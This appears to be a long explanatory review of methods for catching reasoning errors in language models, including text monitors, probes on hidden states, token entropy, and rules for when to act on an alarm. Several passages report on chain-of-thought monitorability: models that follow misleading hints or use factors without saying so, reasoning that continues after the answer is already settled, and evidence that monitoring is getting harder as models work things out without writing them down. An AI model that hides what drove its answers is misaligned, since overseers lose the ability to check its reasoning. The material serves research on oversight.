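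Part of the pattern also reflects the model's style. On problems that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right, Llama3-8B's traces were shorter (40 sentences against 60) and had a larger share of checking (61% against 49%). But Llama3-8B's wrong traces were about as long as its own correct ones (40.7 sentences against 41.1) and contained slightly less checking. In this same-model comparison, only backtracking was clearly more common in wrong traces for all three models. In Llama3-8B, it made up 3.9% of sentences in wrong traces and 2.1% in correct ones.

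The method gave almost no warning of errors on unsatisfiable formulas. The Llama and OLMo models often claimed that a solution existed after trying out candidate values instead of looking for a contradiction. When the method used the complete trace, excluding features tied to the stated answer, it separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91. When it used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROC was 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing. The pattern became visible too late to give a warning, but it was informative enough to diagnose the errors, and the researchers later used it to write a repair prompt.

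### When every equation is true

A trace can be wrong from its first line without containing a single false equation. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. She has nine eggs to sell, so she makes $18. Llama-2-7B-chat instead wrote:

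- 16 × 3 = 48
- 48 − 3 = 45
- 45 − 4 = 41
- 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are correct. The model's only mistake was deciding to multiply the number of eggs laid by the number eaten, which nothing in the question calls for.

Hegde built a detector that combines the wording of a trace with four signals: whether the stated equations are true, whether the trace uses the numbers in the question, whether it computes the kind of quantity the question asks for, and whether each step relies only on given or earlier values. The detector gave the duck-egg trace a score of 0.581, below its alarm threshold of 0.683. Its AUROC on the full test set was 0.741.

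The duck-egg trace is typical of this model's failures. In 67.1% of the model's wrong traces, every stated equation was true. The detector flagged only 12% of the traces in which the model correctly executed a wrong plan, a lower rate than the 18.3% it flagged among correct traces. The detector had access to the completed trace, so a live version using the same signals would have no more information.

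A checker must understand the question to catch such errors. A person who reads "16 × 3" next to the story about the ducks will see the problem at once, and so should a capable language model. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* also reads the question, and it located 92% of misinterpretations, although many of these came from deliberately misleading prompts. A monitor could still miss an error if it misreads the question in the same way as the model it is watching.

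### Changing one number and asking again

Hegde also tested a way to catch wrong plans without a second model to judge them. The method turns the trace into a small program by replacing each number with the quantity it came from. The duck-egg trace becomes "multiply the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, subtract the eggs eaten, subtract the eggs baked, and multiply by the price." Software then changes one number in the question, runs the program with the new number, and asks the model the changed question. The test supports the trace if the model's new answer matches the program's result, and counts against it otherwise.

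| Question | Program's prediction | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price changed from $2 to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs changed from 16 to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Neither new answer matches, so both tests count against the trace. The true answers are included only for the reader, and the method never uses them. The method needs a complete trace and one more response from the model, so it runs in the short interval after the model has finished and before the user sees the answer.

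About 71% of the test questions contained a number that the software could safely change, and 847 of those also had a first trace that it could parse. Of these traces, 31.6% were correct. The share was 60.6% among traces that the test supported and 20.1% among the rest. The test did best on wrong plans and misread questions, the errors that the first detector was worst at catching. It counted against 81.4% of traces with those errors, compared with 45.5% of correct traces. In an analysis that Hegde describes as exploratory, combining the two methods raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.773.

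A mismatch is weak evidence because the model may get the changed question wrong. Llama-2-7B-chat answered only 28.6% of the changed questions correctly. A match can also mislead. If the model had made the same mistake with 32 eggs as with 16, the program would have predicted its answer and the test would have supported a wrong trace. The test supported 40 of the 180 testable traces with a wrong plan in this way.

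Llama-2-7B-chat dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards. It solved 27.8% of the test questions at the first attempt, whereas GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, scored 91.6% on questions from the same collection in the tests for *Beyond Content Safety*. The 67.1% figure is therefore weak evidence about the errors of current models. A stronger model should answer more of the changed questions correctly, which would reduce the false mismatches. But if its remaining errors are more consistent, it will repeat them on the changed question and the test will miss them. Hegde measured neither effect, but did work out how precise an alarm must be for a second attempt to be worthwhile.

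### Whether the text shows what produced the answer

The duck-egg trace appears to contain the plan that led to 82, but some traces omit the cause of the answer, so even a perfect reader could not find it there.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) summarises two kinds of test that established this in 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues altered or cut short the chain of thought and found that models could often still give the same answer. Both studies used older models, but more recent experiments have repeated and refined their findings on models trained to reason.

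*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined when the answer forms by comparing two yes-or-no signals at each step of a trace. The internal signal was whether the model had committed to the correct answer, meaning that the answer had a probability above 0.3 when the hidden state was converted into next-token probabilities. The written signal was whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Across nine open models and seven benchmarks, the two signals agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

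Suppose the internal signal turns on at step 2 of a ten-step trace, and the answer first appears in the text at step 7. The two agree at step 1 and at steps 7 to 10, so the agreement is 50%. Agreement varied by task, from 91% for one model on explicit logic puzzles to 4% for another on a planning task. In 58% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the internal signal was already stable while the text went on as if the model were still deciding. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. A separate study, *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern with probes.

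Some of the mistakes an error monitor finds may therefore be in text that no longer affects the answer. However, the study's internal signal tracks the probability of the *correct* answer, so it will usually show no commitment when a model settles early on a wrong one. As a result, the 61.9% provides little information about traces that are about to fail. A chain of thought also tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where agreement was low.

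Young looked at whether responses mention an outside influence in the chain of thought (the "thinking") or in the answer written for the user. He gave twelve open models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both parts of each response for words connected with the hint.

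| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of these influences, while one that reads the thinking could find evidence of them in about 88% of cases. The thinking-only share varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although truncated responses may have slightly raised the second figure.

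The method is crude because a word such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for reasons unrelated to the hint, and a model can acknowledge a hint without using any of the listed words. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, but the study still counts those responses as influenced by it.

A natural defence of text monitoring is that these failures involve easy questions, on which the model could have answered without writing anything. If a problem is hard enough to require written working, the argument goes, the important influences should appear in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They treated a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving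 the same answer without it. They then compared how often the model gave the answer with a piece of information in the question, p₁, and without it, p₀. The share of these answers that must have depended on the information is at least:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not, then R is 0.2, meaning that at least one in five of the correct diagnoses depended on knowing the sex. On a difficult diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues measured at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a clinical attribute, in cases where the written reasoning was necessary. The models almost never mentioned that either affected the answer.

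These diagnoses were correct, and using a patient's sex to reach them may be good medicine. The result matters for errors because a bad influence could also go unmentioned. A model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, and still use another factor without mentioning it. The method can show how many diagnoses depended on the factor, but not which ones. Bürger and colleagues expect text to remain informative about anything that takes the model many consecutive steps to work out, but their experiments do not test this hypothesis.

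### Monitoring imperfect text

Korbak and colleagues accept that a chain of thought is incomplete and that monitoring it will miss some misbehaviour. They point out that every other known oversight method is also imperfect, and they recommend using this one alongside the rest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

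In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. The text may read like a full account of the reasoning but leave out what determined the answer. They hold that anyone using it as an explanation must check it against the model's computation.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses of the same text. Suppose a user mentions that a colleague got 21 for the sign-error problem, and the model writes the faulty step 3 to arrive at 21. A monitor that flags "50 − (−18) = 32" is right, because the line is false and the answer is wrong. An investigator who concludes from the same line that the model doesn't know how to subtract negative numbers is mistaken, since the colleague's answer caused the error. A monitor only needs the text to differ between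 traces that succeed and traces that fail. Sourav and Balwani's method relies on this difference and doesn't assume that the sentences describe the model's computation.

The disagreement is sharper over how much confidence to place in a trace with no flagged errors. When the monitor flags a visible false step, anyone can check that step. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, because the monitor also flags nothing when the text omits the cause of an error. Barez and colleagues' warning fully applies to a user who reads a fluent, unflagged trace and concludes that the answer must be sound.

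### How monitorability is changing

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it leaves. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect. One way to measure monitorability, used in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, is to multiply the share of bad cases that a monitor flags by the share of good cases that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

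In March 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November its researchers expected monitoring to become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can work out without writing and how far it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without writing, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its output, could increase control over the chain of thought, as could training on text written by other models. The researchers call both properties imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

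The link with text prediction is awkward for developers because better prediction is one of the main aims of initial training. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from tests of new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned about the problem in May. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition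 student an estimated 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student up to an estimated 6 minutes.

This change directly affects ordinary error-checking. If a model solves the sign-error problem without writing anything down, it outputs "21" and there is no step 3 to flag. A text monitor could then check the answer only by solving the problem itself. For now this is mostly a potential problem, since models that can skip the working often still write it. Neither organisation's trend measurements show whether monitors catch fewer ordinary reasoning errors than they did a year ago. The measurements concern the conditions for monitoring and are motivated mainly by worry about misbehaviour.

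Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The reward requires neither labelled examples nor a monitor. The training improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it. In models without such damage, it made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It is less clear that the training would help monitors catch mistakes. The chain of thought that led Llama-2-7B-chat to $82 was highly informative about that answer, but it contained no false equation.

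## Reading internal signals during generation

A live monitor can also track the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens and the hidden states that produce them. It can use either one without interpreting the reasoning, so it may give a warning even when the cause of an error doesn't appear in the text. The monitor needs access to these numbers, which anyone running an open model has but customers of a commercial service usually don't.

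### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If P(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy at that position is:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum covers every token the model could write. Suppose the model in the sign-error example has just written "50 − (−18) =" and only two continuations have any real probability. With logarithms to base 2, which give entropy in bits, the calculation looks like this:

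| P("68") | P("32") | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The last two rows have the same entropy, although in the last one the model is about to make the mistake. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, so it doesn't detect confident errors. High entropy can also be harmless, for instance when the model could begin a sentence with either "So" or "Then".

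Zhu and colleagues averaged token entropy over each segment of their competition-mathematics traces. The average rose sharply at failure onsets compared with nearby segments. Valid segments mostly had low entropy, while invalid ones had a higher mean and a long tail of high values. These group differences do not show how many onsets an entropy-based alarm would catch or how many valid segments it would wrongly flag.

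A live monitor also can't calculate a segment's average entropy until the segment is finished. The team's live detector therefore checks only the first token after each blank line. It fires if that token's entropy exceeds a chosen quantile of the entropies earlier in the trace. With the quantile set at 0.9, the token must have higher entropy than 90% of the earlier tokens. This adapts the alarm to each trace, but a correct trace can easily set it off, because some of its steps will begin with more uncertainty than usual. The evidence for the spike supports this detector only indirectly, since a segment can have high average entropy without an uncertain first token.

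### How a correctness probe works

The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability that the answer is wrong:

p(wrong | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the constant b and the weights w, one for each number in h. For a hidden state of just two numbers, h = (2, −1), with weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.4, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the probability is about 0.67. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same, and it is fast. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes take 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the response takes about 4.3 seconds.

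Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on 100 mathematics problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They labelled each trace by whether its final answer was wrong and read the hidden state at the last token of the finished trace. They fitted a probe at each of several layers and kept the best one. On 200 new problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.96 across five models. Qwen2.5-3B scored highest, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.74, so a method that works well on one model may do much worse on another from the same family.

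For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the first step reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues take the gap as evidence of an error signal that does not appear in the text. But the comparison favours the probe, because the model computes the hidden state from both the question and the first step, while the classifier used only the step. The probe could therefore have been detecting hard problems.

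To check for this, the team compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces scored higher on average in all four ordinary models in the comparison, though only slightly in the 14-billion-parameter one. They did not score higher in a model trained for reasoning, but that model produced both kinds of trace for only 14 problems. The check used whole traces, so it doesn't settle what the first-step probe was detecting.

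The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer. Researchers often read the last generated token, because the model can use all the earlier text when computing it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the tokens stating the answer work better, and uses the end of the first sentence to approximate their position. This suits short responses that begin with the answer. In a long chain of thought, the model may not write the answer until the end, which is too late for an early warning.

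If an operator wants to read a probe's score as a probability, the probe must also be calibrated. For example, about 70% of the traces it scores at 0.70 should be right. Expected calibration error groups traces with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the fraction that are right, weighted by group size. If 80 traces average a score of 0.90 and 85% are right, and another 20 average 0.50 and 60% are right, the error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. A probe that gives every trace the model's overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't separate right traces from wrong ones.

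### What final-answer labels teach a probe

In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe by giving every step of a trace the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. The first two steps of the sign-error trace would therefore be labelled "wrong" although both are true, and the labels would not show where the error is.

Suppose 100 training prefixes look identical to the probe, and 60 of them led to right answers. The probe must give all of them the same score g for the chance of being right. Its average training loss is then:

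−0.6 log g − 0.4 log(1 − g)

The loss is lowest at g = 0.6, the share that ended correctly. The team proved the general result. If h₁ to h_t are the hidden states read up to step t, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V_t is the continuation value, the best possible score is:

g*(h₁, …, h_t) = E[Y | h₁, …, h_t] = E[V_t | h₁, …, h_t]

The probe estimates the expected correctness of the answer, given the hidden states it reads from the prefix. Its score equals the true continuation value only if those states contain all the information in the prefix that affects the outcome. A probe that reads one token per step from two layers may miss some of this information.

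In the sign-error example, 18 of 20 rollouts succeeded after step 2 and 4 of 20 after step 3. An ideal probe's score would therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.2, which would point an investigator towards step 3 but not to the cause of the error. The same team tested whether real probes produce such a drop.

### When the final answer becomes readable

A probe can also predict which answer a model will give, right or wrong. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of doing this from an unfinished trace:

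- **Attention probe:** It gives each token so far a learned weight, combines the hidden states using those weights, and returns a probability for each of four answer options.
- **Forced answer:** Software cuts the reasoning short and makes the same model choose an option immediately.
- **Text monitor:** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the partial trace and names the option the model seems to favour, or replies "N/A" if the text does not yet show one.

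The team tested these methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well above chance from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The team measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, where 0 means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text still lagged noticeably on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. The team instructed the monitor to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which may have widened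 these gaps.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer can already be read from its internal signals. Most of the team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose online summary, *Reasoning Theater*, says the term is not meant to imply deception.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces show the difference. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model's text went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for option B after the text had covered every option. At step 38 the text mentioned a difference between versions of Python, and both the text and the probe then switched to another option. A confident prediction of the final answer can therefore be premature.

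This probe would not detect an error by itself. On the sign-error problem, a similar probe might predict "21" before the model writes it, but someone would still need to know that 21 is wrong. The probe's confidence can still help stop unnecessary reasoning. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept about 97% of the accuracy.

A linear probe that read only one token did little better than guessing at this task. Its accuracy averaged 31.85% across all positions in the MMLU-Redux traces, compared with 87.98% for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, which suggests that the original attention probe decoded the answer from the hidden states rather than computing it itself.

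### Combining readings over a long trace

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) also found that a single token is a poor guide. The researchers ran a probe at every token and called the resulting series of scores a trajectory. Each score depended on how the probe combined, or pooled, the hidden states up to that token. The table shows three pooling methods applied to one internal feature with values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 at four successive tokens.

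| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average so far | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Maximum so far | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using only the last token loses the evidence from token 2 as soon as the next token arrives. Averaging keeps some of that evidence, but each new token changes the average less as the trace grows. Taking the maximum keeps the strongest value. The probe takes the maximum of each of many features and then combines these maxima into one score, so the score can still fall.

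Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared last-token scoring, average pooling and maximum pooling at predicting whether a model's answer would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 0.72 for the last token, 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for maximum pooling. Last-token scores also jumped by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, too much to give a usable trajectory. In their ICML 2026 abstract, which covered four models, they had reported that average pooling was close to random. The revised results do not support that, and using some form of pooling appears to matter more than which form is used. Yuan and colleagues had good results from single tokens, but their main probe was always applied at the end of a finished trace, while a live probe has to work at any position.

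Mathematical errors were much harder to predict than harmful answers. With maximum pooling, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.76 on the MATH dataset and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. The low end is worse than guessing, though counting answers in the wrong format as errors lowered one model's score. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, such as its trend and how much it fluctuated. When they held out one category of MATH problems at a time, it raised the AUROC by an average of 6.3 points. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, it did not improve the AUROC for five of the seven models.

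The trajectory classifier nearly reached its best performance on mathematics after only 5% of the chain of thought. The team suggests that instability appears almost immediately in traces that will fail. The classifier may instead mostly recognise difficult questions, since its inputs include the probe's scores on the question itself.

### Invented names, dates and citations

A probe can flag a particular word as wrong if its training labels mark which words are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. To produce the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item in a large set of model responses and marked it as supported or not. Each probe scored every token using activations from a layer 95% of the way through the model. An item's score was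 the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

For Llama-3.3-70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long factual responses, compared with 0.71 for both token entropy and semantic entropy, a slower method that samples several responses and measures how much their meanings vary. A version that also adjusted the model's own weights reached 0.90. It caught 72% of invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In a response with 80 supported items and 20 invented ones, that would mean about 14 correct flags and 8 false ones. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for practical deployment.

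The labels were imperfect. When the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The method can also miss a false relationship between real things, such as a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery.

Labelling each token in a chain of thought is harder, because a bad inference often has no clear boundaries. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had four language models mark the faulty passages in mathematical solutions, then trained a small detector on their combined marks. The detector reads the finished text instead of the hidden states, so it needs no probe but cannot warn of errors during generation. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes generally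 score lower at locating each faulty token than at judging a whole response.

### Whether probes work on new tasks

The probes for invented facts partly carried over to mathematics. On MATH, the simple probe for Llama-3.3-70B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86, although it was trained only on factual items. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.85, no better than semantic entropy. Probes also transferred better from long responses to short ones, where they scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short responses, than from short responses to long ones, where the gap was about 0.10.

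*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between 25 reasoning tasks. The probes separated "recovering" hidden states from "failed" ones, a somewhat different target from the correctness of a whole trace. A probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, but the scores were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, and probes trained on arithmetic reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types.

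A probe's high score on a mixture of tasks can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 school problems right, but only 40 out of 100 competition problems. A probe that only recognises which set a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.81 on the combined set, but it could not find the wrong answers within either set. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on types of reasoning. If each type comes from a different benchmark, a probe can appear to recognise the type of reasoning when it is recognising the benchmark.

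### Predicting failure without finding the step

In their October 2026 experiments, Subhnil and colleagues compared probes with simple alternatives that use no hidden states. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models. Their main probe read hidden states from layers 23 and 24 at one token per step and combined the readings from all steps so far. At the final step, it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

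A classifier using only eleven features of the text came close to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Its features included how often the trace checked or revised its work, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. Before testing the probes, the team had decided to require an advantage of 0.05 over the best alternative, and the probe's advantage was smaller than that. Combining the probe's score with the text features raised the AUROC by roughly 0.04, so the hidden states did add some information. But when the team removed the influence of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables, the probe's own AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

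The probe was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.014 and 0.024, but it missed most wrong answers. The table shows the share of wrong traces that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

A probe can be well calibrated and still have a high miss rate because only about 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong. If a group of traces has a 60% success rate, a calibrated probe gives them all 0.6 and misses the 40% that fail. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

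The 8B pattern, in which near misses tend to score lower than traces lost at one step, depends on how the probe was trained, so a low score does not by itself show that a wrong trace is worth another attempt. When the team paired a random trace lost at one step with a random near miss, the main probe rated the lost trace more likely to be right 76% of the time. A second probe, reading the same stored hidden states, did so only 40% of the time. For wrong traces, the team had trained the second probe on the share of successful rollouts at each tested step instead of the final answer. That target favours near misses, which by definition still have some successful rollouts at the end. The probes also differed in other ways, including whether they could read later steps, so the training targets may not explain the whole reversal.

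The team then tested whether probes could find the unrecoverable step. The comparison was a length rule, which always picks the same fraction f of the way through a trace of L steps:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the step that rollouts identified.

| Test | Probe | Length rule | Runs in which the probe won |
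|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, probe trained to find the step | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 8B, probe trained on rollout results | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

These conditions favored the probes, because both had access to the finished trace. The length rule can't be used during generation either, because it needs the trace's total length. Another 4B probe, trained on final answers, picked the step where its score fell most, and it also did worse than the length rule. An ideal probe's score would drop at the unrecoverable step, but the actual drop was barely visible. At 8B, the main probe's score was 0.035 lower there than at other steps, but only 0.005 lower than at steps a similar distance through the trace.

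There are signs that hidden states contain some information about the step. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, although the advantage was not statistically clear under another. Subhnil and colleagues also describe two problems that could have hidden a better result:

- **Stored hidden states:** A processing error made the probes read up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one. The team did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.
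- **Noisy labels:** The reference steps rest on few rollouts. The team thinks this was the more serious problem, because even a perfect probe would disagree with some of the labels.

The misplaced readings may also have lowered the detection scores, since the probe could have missed text near the final answer. The experiments therefore leave open whether a better probe could locate the step, especially in other models or on easier problems.

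### What a probe's alarm leaves unsaid

Suppose a calibrated probe gives three unfinished traces the same 20% chance of ending correctly, and so raises the same alarm for each. The first contains the sign error, which the model would correct in a fifth of its continuations. The second is a correct start on a problem the model rarely solves. The third misreads the question, and the model has no chance of recovering, but the probe does not distinguish it from other traces that sometimes succeed.

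The operator cannot tell from the score whether there is a false line to correct, which line it is, what caused it, or whether a fresh attempt would do better. For the sign error, restarting from the end of step 2 would raise the chance of success to 90%, but restarting the second trace would probably fail again.

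## Turning an alarm into a correction

An alarm on the sign-error trace doesn't correct the answer by itself, so the detector's usefulness depends on what is done in response. Restarting before step 3 could correct the answer, but restarting after a false alarm could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What an operator can do

The operator, or software acting for the operator, has six main options.

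| Action | How it can help | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the trace | Saves computation and withholds a likely wrong answer | Cuts off a trace that would have ended correctly |
| Retry from the problem | Removes the faulty working | Discards sound working, and the new attempt may fail |
| Branch from an earlier step | Keeps the sound part, such as steps 1 and 2 | Keeps the mistake if it came before the restart point |
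| Prompt a check | Gives the model a chance to find its own slip | Can lead the model to abandon a sound argument |
| Warn the user | Leaves the answer in place for the user to check | Can cause users to doubt right answers or ignore warnings |
| Pass to a person | Adds knowledge the model lacks | Takes time, and the person may also be wrong |

Removing the earlier reasoning makes a retry more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this on picture puzzles with two Qwen models. When a model was heading for a wrong answer, removing its earlier reasoning made it 32 to 39 percentage points less likely to keep that answer. But the model found the right answer only slightly more often, and it made more errors on puzzles it had been getting right.

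### The break-even rule

The repair rate R is the share of flagged wrong answers that an action makes right. The damage rate D is the share of flagged right answers that it makes wrong. If a detector flags N answers and a share π of them are truly wrong, acting on all of them changes the number of right answers by:

gain = N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

The gain is positive when πR is greater than (1 − π)D. Moving both π terms to the same side gives π(R + D) > D, and therefore:

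π > D / (R + D)

The share π is the detector's precision. Hegde derived this rule for retries on mathematics problems. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Its precision is 80/170, or 47%. The table shows the results of two actions.

| | R = 0.3, D = 0.1 | R = 0.123, D = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 24 | 9.8 |
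| Right answers spoiled | 9 | 13.5 |
| Net change | +15 | about −4 |
| Break-even precision | 25% | 55% |

The detector is identical in both columns, but it helps in one and does harm in the other.

If the correction is a fresh attempt and the model solves a given question with probability s each time, the new attempt repairs a wrong answer with probability s and spoils a right one with probability 1 − s. The break-even precision is then 1 − s, the model's failure rate on that question. Replacing an answer is therefore worthwhile only if the existing answer is more likely to be wrong than a new one would be.

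Acting on an alarm also uses resources, such as a reviewer's time. If the operator values the resources for each action at k right answers, the threshold rises to (D + k)/(R + D). Suppose a human reviewer corrects 90% of wrong answers (R = 0.9) and spoils 1% of right ones (D = 0.01). If we leave out the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile once precision exceeds about 1.1%. If the operator values the time for each review at a tenth of a right answer, the threshold is 12%. A warning has no fixed repair rate, because its effect depends on whether users check the answer and can correct it.

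### False alarms over a whole trace

False alarms add up when a monitor checks every step. If each check wrongly flags a sound step 2% of the time, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 steps is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The monitor would therefore flag about 64% of sound traces, or about 573 of the 900 right answers in the example above. Even if it also caught all 100 wrong answers, the better of the two actions would repair 30 answers and spoil 57. Real checks on the same trace often agree, which lowers the share of sound traces flagged, and if all 50 always agreed, that share would be only 2%.

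Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, describe a way to limit false alarms over a whole trace, using the step scores from any existing monitor. At each step t, a classifier estimates the probability g_t that the trace will succeed, based on the scores so far. The method then computes how much more likely those scores are in a failing trace than in a successful one:

M_t = [(1 − g_t) / g_t] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

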